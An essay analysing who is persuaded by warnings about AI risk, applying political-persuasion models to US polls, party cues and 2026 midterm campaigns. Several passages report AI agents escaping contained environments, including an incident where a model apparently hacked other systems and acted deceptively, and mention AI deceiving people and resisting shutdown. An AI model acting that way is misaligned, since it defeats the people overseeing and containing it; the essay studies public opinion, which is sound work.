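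Zaller objects that Goren corrected for all of this noise, whatever its cause. In Zaller's account of survey answers, inattentive people waver because they hold conflicting considerations, so Goren removed some of the wavering that the model describes. Zaller reanalyzed two of Goren's tests, applying the same correction at every level of information. The link between values and opinions was then about 60 percent stronger in the best-informed third than in the worst-informed third. That difference is substantial, though it comes from two tests, and inattentive people still connected their values to policies to some degree. Neither Zaller nor Goren could observe how much of their wavering came from the question and how much from the person.

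Awareness matters more for connecting issues that have no obvious connection. In a 1990 survey of 960 Americans, Zaller compared views on economics with views on traditional morality. Among the least informed, moving from one end of the economic scale to the other went with a shift of 0.06 on a zero-to-one moral scale, compared with 0.67 among the best informed. People can see that individualism and opposition to food stamps go together without following politics, but they need to follow it to learn that the same party favors low taxes and restrictions on abortion. Zaller conceded that his book had not distinguished these two kinds of consistency. If awareness helps mainly with the second kind, it should produce resistance only when people have to learn from politics how a message relates to their values.

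All of this concerns only acceptance. Goren's result removes a reason to expect that people with middling awareness change their minds most, but he did not test this directly. He measured how well people's opinions matched their values at one moment, not who changed during a campaign.

### Self-esteem and intelligence

Psychologists tested the parent theory, McGuire's account of reception and yielding, on traits other than political awareness. Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood pooled earlier persuasion experiments in *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability* (1992). They found that people with moderate self-esteem changed their minds more than people with low or high self-esteem, as the theory predicts. They found no such peak in the middle for intelligence, since people of lower intelligence were more easily influenced than people of higher intelligence.

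The self-esteem result shows that persuasion can peak in the middle. But intelligence is more like political awareness than self-esteem is, since intelligence and awareness both help a person follow an argument and find its weak points, and the theory did poorly on intelligence. This is probably because experimenters give their subjects a short and fairly clear message. If nearly everyone can understand the message, intelligence does little to improve reception and mostly increases resistance.

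### Persuasion in parallel

One advantage of experiments is that researchers choose the messages. In real campaigns politicians choose them, and Zaller came to see this as a flaw in studies like his own. President Kennedy privately thought the United States had no prospect of staying in Vietnam, but he did not try to convince voters of it because he expected them to punish him. If politicians only send messages they expect to work, studies of those messages will overestimate how easily leaders move the public.

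The main alternative to the idea that people in the middle are the easiest to persuade comes from experiments. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) concluded from a series of randomized trials that people on both sides of politics change their minds in response to information, in the same direction and by similar amounts. The title refers to a graph in which one line shows how Democrats respond to an argument and another shows how Republicans do. The lines start far apart but have the same slope.

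Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby randomly assigned some people to read a *Wall Street Journal* article in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator then running for president, called for a flat income tax of 14.5 percent. They then asked everyone to rate their support for a flat tax from one to seven. They ran the experiment once with about 1,000 Americans from an online labor market and once with policy professionals, including Washington staffers, journalists and lawyers. Among nonreaders, Democrats and Republicans were a little over one point apart in the online group and about two and a half points apart in the professional group. Coppock (2019) reported in a draft of the book that the article moved Democrats and Republicans in both groups toward the flat tax by between half a point and a full point.

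Coppock had already reached this conclusion in his dissertation, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock 2016), which analyzed 20 survey experiments and found that people's views moved slightly in the direction of the information, whatever their background, initial beliefs or ideology. The later book covers 23 experiments, on subjects that include gun control, immigration, drone strikes and free trade. A typical effect is about five percentage points, and a third to a half of it remains after ten days. The pattern also holds for people with more and less education.

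He does not claim that the effects are identical. A large enough experiment will find that an argument moves Democrats by three points and Republicans by five, a difference he considers too small to matter politically. A campaign might disagree, since the effect on Republicans is two-thirds larger. Small experiments could also miss such differences. When a researcher splits a sample into equal halves, the margin of error on the difference between the two halves' effects is twice the margin on the overall effect. An experiment that measures a five-point overall effect to within two points can therefore measure that difference only to within four.

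Coppock is firmer that arguments do not backfire. Guess and Coppock (2020) did not find that people moved away from the evidence they read. They redesigned the best-known study behind a claim psychologists had made since the 1970s, that evidence on a divisive subject drives people further apart. In the original study, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence and judged for themselves how their views had changed. Guess and Coppock assigned the evidence at random and also asked people directly about the death penalty. More recent work mostly agrees with their result. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 3,000 people gave their opinions on immigration, climate and transgender rights. All but a control group of 500 then read an argument against their position by another member of the public. About 30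 percent of these attempts succeeded, and about 11 percent produced a shift the other way.

Coppock lists Zaller's model among the theories that predict backlash, which is only partly fair. In the model's basic equation, a person who rejects a message does not change their view, because a product of two probabilities cannot be negative. Backlash would require an additional mechanism, such as people also learning from the message which side their opponents are on. The absence of backlash is therefore weak evidence against Zaller's model, and the similar slopes are stronger evidence against it.

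### What forced exposure can explain

Guess and Coppock say that in Zaller's model, people with low awareness are among the least likely to be swayed. That prediction depends on their being able to miss the message. An experiment that forces them to see the arguments removes that possibility, so it doesn't contradict Zaller if they respond.

People who are all made to read the same article still differ in how well they understand it. Senator Paul's article was about 1,000 words long, made a complicated argument and attacked officials whom few readers would have heard of. Suppose half of the inattentive readers understood it and 60 percent of those accepted it, while 90 percent of the attentive readers understood it and a third of those accepted it. The article would change the minds of 30 percent of each group, so the lines would be parallel even though acceptance among those who understood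 it fell steeply with awareness. Researchers could check for this by testing what people remember of an article before asking their opinions.

This can save only part of the theory. In the invented figures that produced a peak in the middle, acceptance fell from 0.80 in the least aware group to 0.10 in the most aware. To hide a fall that steep, understanding would have to be eight times higher in the most aware group than in the least aware, and most of Coppock's messages were probably not difficult enough for that. A gentler decline fits his results better but does not produce a peak. If acceptance fell only from 0.55 to 0.45 across the same five groups, and reception outside the experiment rose from 0.10 to 0.90 as before, the share of people who changed their minds would rise from about 0.06 to about 0.40. Coppock's finding would then imply that the most attentive people move furthest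 in a real campaign because they hear more of it.

Party cues offer the most plausible defense of Zaller's model, in which attentive people resist a message because they know which side it comes from. Coppock (2021) deliberately set such cues aside because he does not consider them persuasive information, though he accepts that they are powerful. In the 2019 draft, he imagined a progressive whose uncle argues for a border wall over Thanksgiving dinner. The progressive comes to favor other spending on border security slightly more, because some of the arguments were good, but opposes the wall slightly more, because it now seems like something that people such as the uncle want. If real campaigns mostly carry cues of this kind and experiments mostly carry arguments, both Zaller and Coppock could be right about the messages they studied.

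The flat tax experiment weakens this defense. The argument came from Rand Paul, a Republican running for president, and policy professionals are about as likely as anyone to know who he is and what his party thinks about taxes. The Democrats among them had the strongest reasons to resist the argument and the knowledge to do it, but they moved toward the flat tax about as much as everyone else.

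## Who has heard the case for AI risk?

Everyone in Coppock's flat tax experiment read Rand Paul's article because researchers gave it to them. Most people have to come across a warning about AI on their own, and pollsters rarely ask whether they have. Pollsters more often ask how much people have heard about AI, or test what they know about it. Someone could report having heard a lot about AI and score well on a knowledge test without ever having heard why AI might be catastrophic.

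### Hearing about AI

Nearly all American adults have heard of AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports five rounds of answers to a question from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, about how much people have heard or read about AI.

| Survey | A lot | A little | Nothing at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% | 59% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 33% | 56% | 10% |
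| August 2024 | 40% | 53% | 6% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 48% | 5% |
| February 2026 | 48% | 48% | 3% |

Before 2026, the question opened with a sentence describing AI as designed to learn human tasks such as recognizing speech or pictures. The 2026 version dropped that sentence, which makes the apparent leveling off in the last row harder to interpret but doesn't affect the earlier rows, where nearly all the growth occurred. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used constant wording, suggests that the leveling off was real. It found that 45 percent of Americans had heard "a great deal" or "a lot" about AI in February and March 2026, and 43 percent had in June and July.

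Young people report hearing the most about AI. In the February 2026 survey, 61 percent of adults under 30 said they had heard a lot about it, compared with 36 percent of those 65 and over. The figure was 55 percent for men and 41 percent for women. Counting independents who lean toward each party, it was 53 percent for Democrats and 45 percent for Republicans. Gottfried and colleagues broke the answers down by income rather than education, and found that 60 percent of upper-income adults had heard a lot, compared with 44 percent of lower-income adults.

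Much of what people have heard about AI seems to concern chatbots. The Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 29 percent of people named chatbots as the first kind of AI that came to mind, while 8 percent named robots or science fiction. Fewer than one in 200 named AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and feature in many of the warnings about AI risk.

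### Knowing how AI works

People who use AI a lot are more confident that they understand it, but they hardly know more about it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey in which 59 percent of Americans said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents also judged whether twelve statements about AI were accurate, and their average score was 48 percent. Guessing would have given about 50 percent, although the comparison is unfair if many people left statements unanswered. Daily users scored 49 percent on average, though 82 percent of them said they understood the basics.

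Many Americans don't know facts about AI that are important to the case for AI risk. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) tested 2,000 American adults on what AI could already do. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, posted it on its website. Just under half knew that AI can deceive people, and even fewer knew that it can take action to avoid being shut down. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 41.5 percent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Reception of an argument requires understanding it, and a person who believes this may think a warning about AI escaping control is about criminals using chatbots.

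### Hearing that AI could be catastrophic

The longest series of surveys on the risk argument itself comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival. It asks people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within the next hundred years. Anyone who lists AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as aware of the risk, but an answer of "technology" does not count. The share counted as aware was 7 percent in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in December 2025. It reached 34 percent in 2026, according to the organization's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk).

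Each survey had about 300 participants, so a difference as small as that between 12 and 15 percent could easily be chance. The latest rise of ten points has a margin of error of about seven, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from three to seventeen points. That is too imprecise to support the post's title, which claims that awareness is growing faster than before. But the overall rise from 7 to 34 percent is much too large for sampling error to explain.

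The choice of participants is a bigger problem. The Observatory recruits them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) excludes polls that anyone can sign up for because their results can be badly biased. It cites one in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3 percent in a randomly recruited panel. The Observatory's question avoids the worst of this because participants type their answers, and careless clicking cannot produce the word "AI". But people who take online studies for money have probably heard more about AI than average. Some may also have a chatbot write their answers, and a chatbot would very likely include AI in a list of extinction risks. If more participants have done this since 2022, it has inflated both the share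 who name AI and the growth in that share.

Even with a perfect sample, the question would not measure only whether people have heard the argument. Colin read the newspaper warning and rejected it, so he would list other things and count as unaware. Someone who takes AI risk seriously but thinks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are all more likely would also count as unaware. But a person who writes "robots" after watching a film counts as aware without having heard the argument. Otto, who reported the December 2025 result for the Observatory, called the question "a rough measurement method" and did not consider the 24 percent very meaningful by itself.

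Asking people directly gives a much higher number. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released at the end of September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Some of them may not have heard the argument before, because the question itself introduces the idea, as a forced-exposure experiment does. Many may also have been thinking of human misuse, since 52 percent in the same poll were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own.

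### Who is not paying attention?

Only 3 percent of Americans in the February 2026 survey were completely unaware of AI. Half of them were unsure how it would affect society, compared with 8 percent of people who had heard a lot about it. More people have heard of AI but follow it little. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 47 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month had heard little or nothing about it, compared with 9 percent of heavy users. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30 percent of people 65 and over had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 5 percent of people under 30.

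Warnings also appear in media that inattentive people may not follow. Bryson Gillette divided adults into three groups by how many of 16 questions about AI's abilities they answered correctly. The top group got its information about AI mainly from science communicators and traditional news, and the other two relied on social media and traditional news. An interview with an AI researcher on a science podcast would therefore mostly reach people who already know a good deal about AI, while a story on the evening news could reach all three groups.

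Such stories appeared in the summer of 2026. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major incidents in which AI agents escaped the closed software environments meant to contain them. Enns's point about war news applies here, because someone who would never follow an argument about future AI systems can still tell that a headline about an escaped agent is bad news. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that the incidents, the media attention they got, and faster progress in AI may have caused the latest rise in its series. The timing fits, but the surveys were many months apart and cannot separate these causes.

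Even so, many people can miss a heavily covered story. Most members of focus groups run by the research firm Engagious (2026) had not heard of that summer's incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Focus groups are too small to give a national figure.

### Who counts as moderately aware?

The middle of the public looks different depending on which measure of awareness one uses.

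| Source and measure | Middle category | Share of adults | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues: heard about AI | "A little" | 48% | More often older people and women |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: heard about AI | "A moderate amount" | 34% | More often people 65 and over and light users of AI |
| Bryson Gillette: knows what AI can do | 8 to 11 correct out of 16 | 61% | Much like adults overall |
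| Existential Risk Observatory: names AI as an extinction risk | None | – | – |

The Observatory sorts people only into aware and unaware, so its results cannot show a peak at moderate awareness. The Pew question has a middle answer, "a little," but the people who choose it are no longer in the middle of the public. In 2022, 26 percent of adults had heard more than this group and 15 percent had heard less. By 2026, 48 percent had heard more and 3 percent had heard less. A campaign that targets this group as moderately aware is now addressing the less aware half of the country.

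The measures pick out different people, and the difference is clearest by age. Adults under 30 are the most likely to say they have heard a lot about AI, but people aged 18 to 34 make up 36 percent of Bryson Gillette's lowest-scoring group, and people 55 and over make up 47 percent of its highest-scoring group. For example, a retired biology teacher who reads the science pages but has never used a chatbot might say she has heard a little about AI, the middle answer to the Pew question, and get 13 questions right, which puts her in the top group on the test. A 23-year-old delivery driver who uses a chatbot every day might say he has heard a lot but get seven right, which puts him in the bottom group.

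Answers to these questions are also unstable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,240 people twice, about four months apart, and their answers about how much they had heard correlated at only 0.56. Since the national figures barely moved, much of the change was probably people answering the same question inconsistently. Many people who were in the middle in the spring would not have been there in the summer.

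None of these measures is a good substitute for political awareness. Older Americans usually do better on political quizzes, but they report hearing less about AI. The biology teacher's answer to the Pew question doesn't show whether she knows which party wants to regulate AI companies.

### How rising awareness should move the peak

As more people hear the case for AI risk, the largest change of opinion should shift toward less politically aware people. The earlier example with five groups can show how far it shifts. This assumes that the example's acceptance figures and the steepness of its reception curve stay the same, and that the Observatory's figures of 7 and 34 percent measure average reception. The last column shows a hypothetical future in which three-quarters of the public has heard the argument.

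| Political awareness | Change at 7% reception | Change at 34% reception | Change at 75% reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Low | 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Middle | 0.015 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| High | 0.021 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Highest | 0.021 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

When reception is 7 percent, the two most aware groups change most. At 34 percent, change peaks between the middle and high groups, and at 75 percent it peaks in the low group. The public's current level of reception is uncertain. The Observatory misses people like Colin, so reception could be higher than 34 percent and the peak lower on the awareness scale. But its online participants probably hear more than most people do, so reception could also be lower and the peak higher on the scale.

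The table's totals include people who changed their minds early on. If reception rose from 34 to 75 percent, there would be about 26 new converts per hundred people in the lowest group, 37 in the low group, 29 in the middle, 10 in the high group and 2 in the highest. A campaign starting now would therefore gain more from the lowest group than from the two highest combined.

More news about AI would have this effect only if it included the case for AI risk. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI nearly doubled between 2022 and 2026, but people who read about homework and chatbots in those years are no more likely to have come across a warning about human extinction.

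The table also assumes that politically aware people are more resistant, but Bryson Gillette's results suggest otherwise, at least among people who know about AI. After reading a description of superhuman AI, 79 percent of the highest-scoring group called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop it, compared with 65 percent of the middle group and 48 percent of the lowest. But two of the facts in the test, that AI can deceive people and can resist being shut down, are part of the case for AI risk. Some people may have scored well because they had already heard that case and accepted it.

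## Do attentive people resist messages about AI risk?

Warnings about AI risk can persuade moderately attentive people most only if highly attentive people reject more of the warnings they hear. In Zaller's account, they can do this because of cueing messages, which are information about a warning's partisan or ideological implications. Politicians supply most of these cues, so resistance to the case for AI risk should depend on whether party leaders disagree about it and how many voters know that they do.

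### When leaders agree and when they split

Zaller's 1992 book describes a mainstream effect and a polarization effect. The mainstream effect occurs when the leaders of both parties back a position. Attentive people then hear mostly arguments for it and have no party reason to reject them, so support rises with political awareness among both Democrats and Republicans. The polarization effect occurs when the leaders split. Attentive people follow their own side, while inattentive people in the two parties still hold similar views because they have heard little from anyone, so the gap between the parties widens with awareness. Zaller saw both effects in public opinion on the Vietnam War. In 1964, when few prominent politicians opposed the war, support for it rose with awareness among both liberals and conservatives. By 1970, leaders had divided, and the most aware liberals and conservatives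 were the furthest apart.

If leaders agree about AI risk, opinion change should keep rising with awareness, as in the earlier example where everyone accepted the warning at the same rate. If Democratic leaders back the warnings and Republican leaders dismiss them, attentive Democrats should be the easiest people to convince and attentive Republicans among the hardest. Opinion change could then peak at moderate awareness among Republicans but not among Democrats.

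Telling the patterns apart requires opinions broken down by both party and awareness. Pollsters usually publish a breakdown by only one or the other, but the overall party gap still gives a rough limit on how much of the disagreement can be confined to the most aware people. Suppose each party has equal numbers of people with low, middling and high awareness, and the parties disagree only in the high group. The gap in that group is then three times the overall gap. An overall gap of two points could mean a gap of six points among the most aware. An overall gap of 22 points would require a gap of 66 points in that group, which is hard to believe, so some of the disagreement must extend to less attentive people.

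### How far apart are the parties?

Democrats and Republicans barely differed on AI risk in October 2025. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), the Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults, found that 49 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. Even if the whole difference came from the most politically aware third, the parties would differ by only about five points in that group.

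The survey doesn't fit the agreement pattern well either. If attentive people in both parties had been absorbing the same warnings, worry should have risen with education, which is a rough stand-in for awareness. But 48 percent of people with a high school education or less gave AI one of the top two risk ratings, the same share as among college graduates. Perhaps educated people were hearing about as many promises as warnings. The question was also broad, so someone worried about losing a job could give the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

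Support for AI research looks more like a result of agreement among leaders. Eom and colleagues found that 39 percent of the least educated group and 61 percent of college graduates supported industry funding for it, while Democrats and Republicans differed by only four points. Support was also above average among people who follow news about the political and ethical side of new technologies. These results are suggestive, but the tables report party and education separately, so they don't show whether support rises with education within each party. The message attentive Americans had absorbed by late 2025 may have been that AI is worth developing.

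The parties were also close in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Among Democrats, 88 percent supported a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, compared with 83 percent of Republicans. Similarly, 84 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can control it. Only about 339 of the respondents were Republicans, so a five-point gap could easily be chance. The format probably raised the totals too, since some people agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads out.

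More importantly, these questions carried no party labels. The answers show that Republican values do not by themselves turn people against keeping AI under control. They do not show whether attentive Republicans would still agree if a Democratic senator made the proposal. Republicans supported some measures more than Democrats did, and the largest gap in the poll was over export controls, which 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported. A message about keeping technology from China seems to suit Republican predispositions better than one about government safety standards.

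In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the gap had nearly closed, with 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Overall public concern rose over this period, so it must have risen faster among Democrats. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the parties rated AI companies about equally in 2024, but that two years later Democrats viewed them much more negatively and Republicans more positively.

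This shift coincided with Donald Trump's return to the White House. The budget deficit similarly worried whichever party was out of power. Two polls from September 2026 show how much the gap now depends on the question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters.

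| Survey | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eom and colleagues | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| AI Policy Institute | Powerful AI needs a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| *Trump and AI* | Prioritize safety over innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| AI Policy Institute | More concerned than excited about AI | 61% | 52% | 9 |
| Labow | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |
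| *Trump and AI* | Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86% | 18% | 68 |

Democrats and Republicans differ most on questions their leaders dispute. Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and the parties differ by 22 points on its pace. Hardly any politician argues against keeping AI under human control, and Labow found that similar shares of both parties considered it a high priority for the government. Zaller would expect this pattern, but it could also appear if some people treated the question about pace as one about how the country is being run, which they could answer without knowing anything about AI policy.

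### What the parties told voters in 2026

Early in the campaign, GZERO Media reported that Democrats had yet to settle on a coherent AI strategy, though some candidates had begun to attack data centers over electricity bills. By the end, the parties' positions were clearer. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that Trump had pushed back against a slowdown for fear of giving China an advantage. Babin (2026), a Republican congressman, made the same case in *Trump sees the China threat*, presenting AI as a race that depends on smart policy rather than government control. After the election, Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, claimed the opposite position for the Democrats. Colin could tell from the headlines alone which side was his.

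He would get a more confusing picture if he read further. Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, had introduced her own bill on catastrophic AI risk with a Republican, Jay Obernolte. She also recalls that in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from the Republicans' main budget bill. In *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, published in *The American Conservative*, Nicastro (2026) called the need for a political response to AI increasingly urgent.

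Many Republican voters also disagree with their leaders on this. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against blocking state AI laws. They told each respondent about one local candidate and randomly varied the candidate's party and position on AI. Trump voters became more favorable toward Republican candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children, and Harris voters did the same for Democratic candidates with that position. In Michigan and Louisiana, Republican-leaning voters turned strongly against candidates who wanted to block state laws, although the White House was pushing to block them. Toscano and Stone advise caution about what people say would change their vote. Still, respondents who knew the candidate's party did not treat AI regulation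 as an exclusively Democratic position.

The campaign groups deliberately worked with both parties. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counted $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The industry's main network, Leading the Future, had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. So did Public First, a network funded largely by the AI company Anthropic. Public First wants binding safety rules and wants the issue to be identified with both parties. Another group, Tomorrow Together, wanted to make Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry. If it succeeds, it will supply the kind of partisan cue that Public First has tried to avoid.

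The results may help Tomorrow Together. The Democrats Public First backed won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost, so the politicians who owe something to the safety movement are now mainly Democrats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave, in which Republicans of all kinds lost. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. But who is left in Congress to speak about AI may matter more for later cues than why those Republicans lost.

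Candidates who talked about AI seldom mentioned catastrophe. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collects remarks from victory speeches, including Sherrod Brown's "I do not work for data centers" in Ohio. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also focuses mainly on data centers, and the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on them. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided most people's votes. Both can be true, because voters can call several things major when an interviewer lists them. Voters now have much clearer cues about regulation and data centers than about whether AI could escape human control, so an attentive Republican would have to connect the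 two.

Many voters had not picked up even the clearest cue. When *Trump and AI* asked whether Trump put innovation or safety first, 42 percent of Republicans answered innovation, 28 percent answered safety, and 30 percent were unsure. On another question, 42 percent of Republicans were unsure what they thought of his handling of AI policy, though almost none were unsure about his performance as president. If the Republicans who know the cue are mostly the attentive ones, their party now meets the conditions for a division pattern.

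But some Republicans who knew the cue did not follow it. In the same poll, 73 percent of Republicans put safety first themselves, and 42 percent thought Trump favored innovation. Those shares add up to 115 percent, so at least 15 percent of Republicans must be in both groups. That is more than a third of the Republicans who thought Trump favored innovation, and the true share could be much higher. These Republicans are presumably among the more attentive people in his party.

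### Warnings from company leaders and from events

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and mid-August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

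For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. This worked much better, and participants stopped dismissing the risks as fearmongering. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

These were small focus groups with no control group, and the script changed between the rounds in addition to the incident. The second script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a complaint that AI makes people dumber with a higher-scoring one that AI is dehumanizing. The incident, either script change, or a different mix of participants could explain why people were more receptive in the second round.

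Party cues do not easily explain why conservatives discounted the executives. Musk had spent heavily to elect Trump, so conservatives who judged messengers by party had a reason to listen to him, at least. Perhaps conservatives were suspicious of people warning about a product they sell, though it is unclear why liberals would be less suspicious. Engagious sorted participants by ideology but did not compare attentive with inattentive ones, so the tests provide little evidence about whether awareness produces resistance. They suggest that the main obstacle for the incident was reception, since people who heard about it needed little convincing.

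After hearing about present harms and future risks, conservatives grudgingly accepted government regulation, but they were more receptive to specific measures, such as making companies report dangerous incidents, than to "more regulation" in general. This fits Zaller's account rather well, because the word "regulation" is a cue that connects the proposal to a dislike of bureaucracy many conservatives already have. Someone like Colin would probably make the connection without the word, whereas a less attentive conservative might not. Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so people who resist an argument for a policy can still support the policy.

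### Resistance without party cues

Attentive people may also resist warnings for a reason unrelated to party, which is that they already know counterarguments, such as that earlier predictions about AI failed or that a slowdown would only help China. The available evidence is indirect, but it points the other way. When Toscano and Stone showed people quotations without the speakers' names, only 32 percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation rather than a risk to fear, and 31 percent disagreed. Engagious also tested a script praising AI, and participants did not believe many of its claims. Counterarguments that persuade so few people seem unlikely to lead many of them to reject a warning, though attentive people may know better ones. Bryson Gillette's best-informed respondents were also the most willing to accept the extinction argument.

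Frequent use could make people resist messages about AI risk because their own experience of AI is mostly harmless. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on responses from more than 10,000 Americans, reported that daily users had highly positive opinions of AI, whereas the public was more likely to call it a bad thing than a good one, by 44 to 35 percent. Only 6 percent of adults used AI every day in their personal lives. This doesn't show that use causes approval, since people who already like AI are more likely to use it every day. People can also like today's AI and fear what its successors might do.

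Young adults use AI far more than older adults, so comparing the two groups is a crude way to check whether using AI makes people resist messages about its risks. If it did, young adults should be consistently less worried, but they are less worried in some surveys and more worried in others.

| Survey | Answer | Youngest group | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | More concerned than excited about AI | 41% (18–34) | 73% |
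| Civiqs | Do not trust AI to be safe | 67% (18–34) | 64% |
| Eom and colleagues | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 57% (18–25) | 44% |

Question wording probably explains much of the disagreement. A young person who uses a chatbot for homework can be excited about AI and still consider it dangerous, so young adults look least worried when the question makes them choose between excitement and concern. It is still unknown whether using a chatbot makes people reject warnings about AI. Researchers could test this by giving some nonusers a chatbot for a few months and then showing all participants the same argument about AI risk.

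People who work on AI are divided over the warnings, even though they have the most obvious motive to resist them, since their income may depend on AI, and have had more chances than anyone to hear both sides. Ortutay and Sanders noted that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown. According to Gage, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, while Anthropic researchers gave to Public First's super PACs and AI industry employees helped fund another group that targets industry-backed candidates. Donors are unusually committed, so they cannot represent everyone in the field, but they do show that working on AI leads people to firm opinions on both sides. An engineer who has spent years arguing about AI risk may be hard to persuade in either direction, but that would be because one more argument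 adds little to the many they already know.

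## Who shifts most when shown arguments about AI risk?

Researchers can test whether well-informed people are harder to persuade about AI risk by showing everyone the same message and comparing how far their opinions shift. The shifts should get smaller as awareness rises if knowledge helps people resist the message, and should be about equal, like those Coppock found on other issues, if knowledge makes no difference. The shifts could also get larger as awareness rises if the message is difficult and knowledgeable people understand more of it.

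Most researchers who have run such experiments on AI report only an average shift. A few break it down by knowledge, but they measure awareness of AI rather than political awareness.

### A public talk at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard for a public talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on why its two authors expect superhuman AI to cause human extinction. One of them, Nate Soares, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

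Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed attendees before and after the event. Both surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The second survey also asked how much people had heard or read about arguments for AI risk before that day.

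| Heard before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 1 | – | – | – |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The more people had already heard about AI risk, the less their estimates of it rose when they were shown the arguments. The correlation was −0.38, which is moderately strong and unlikely to be due to chance.

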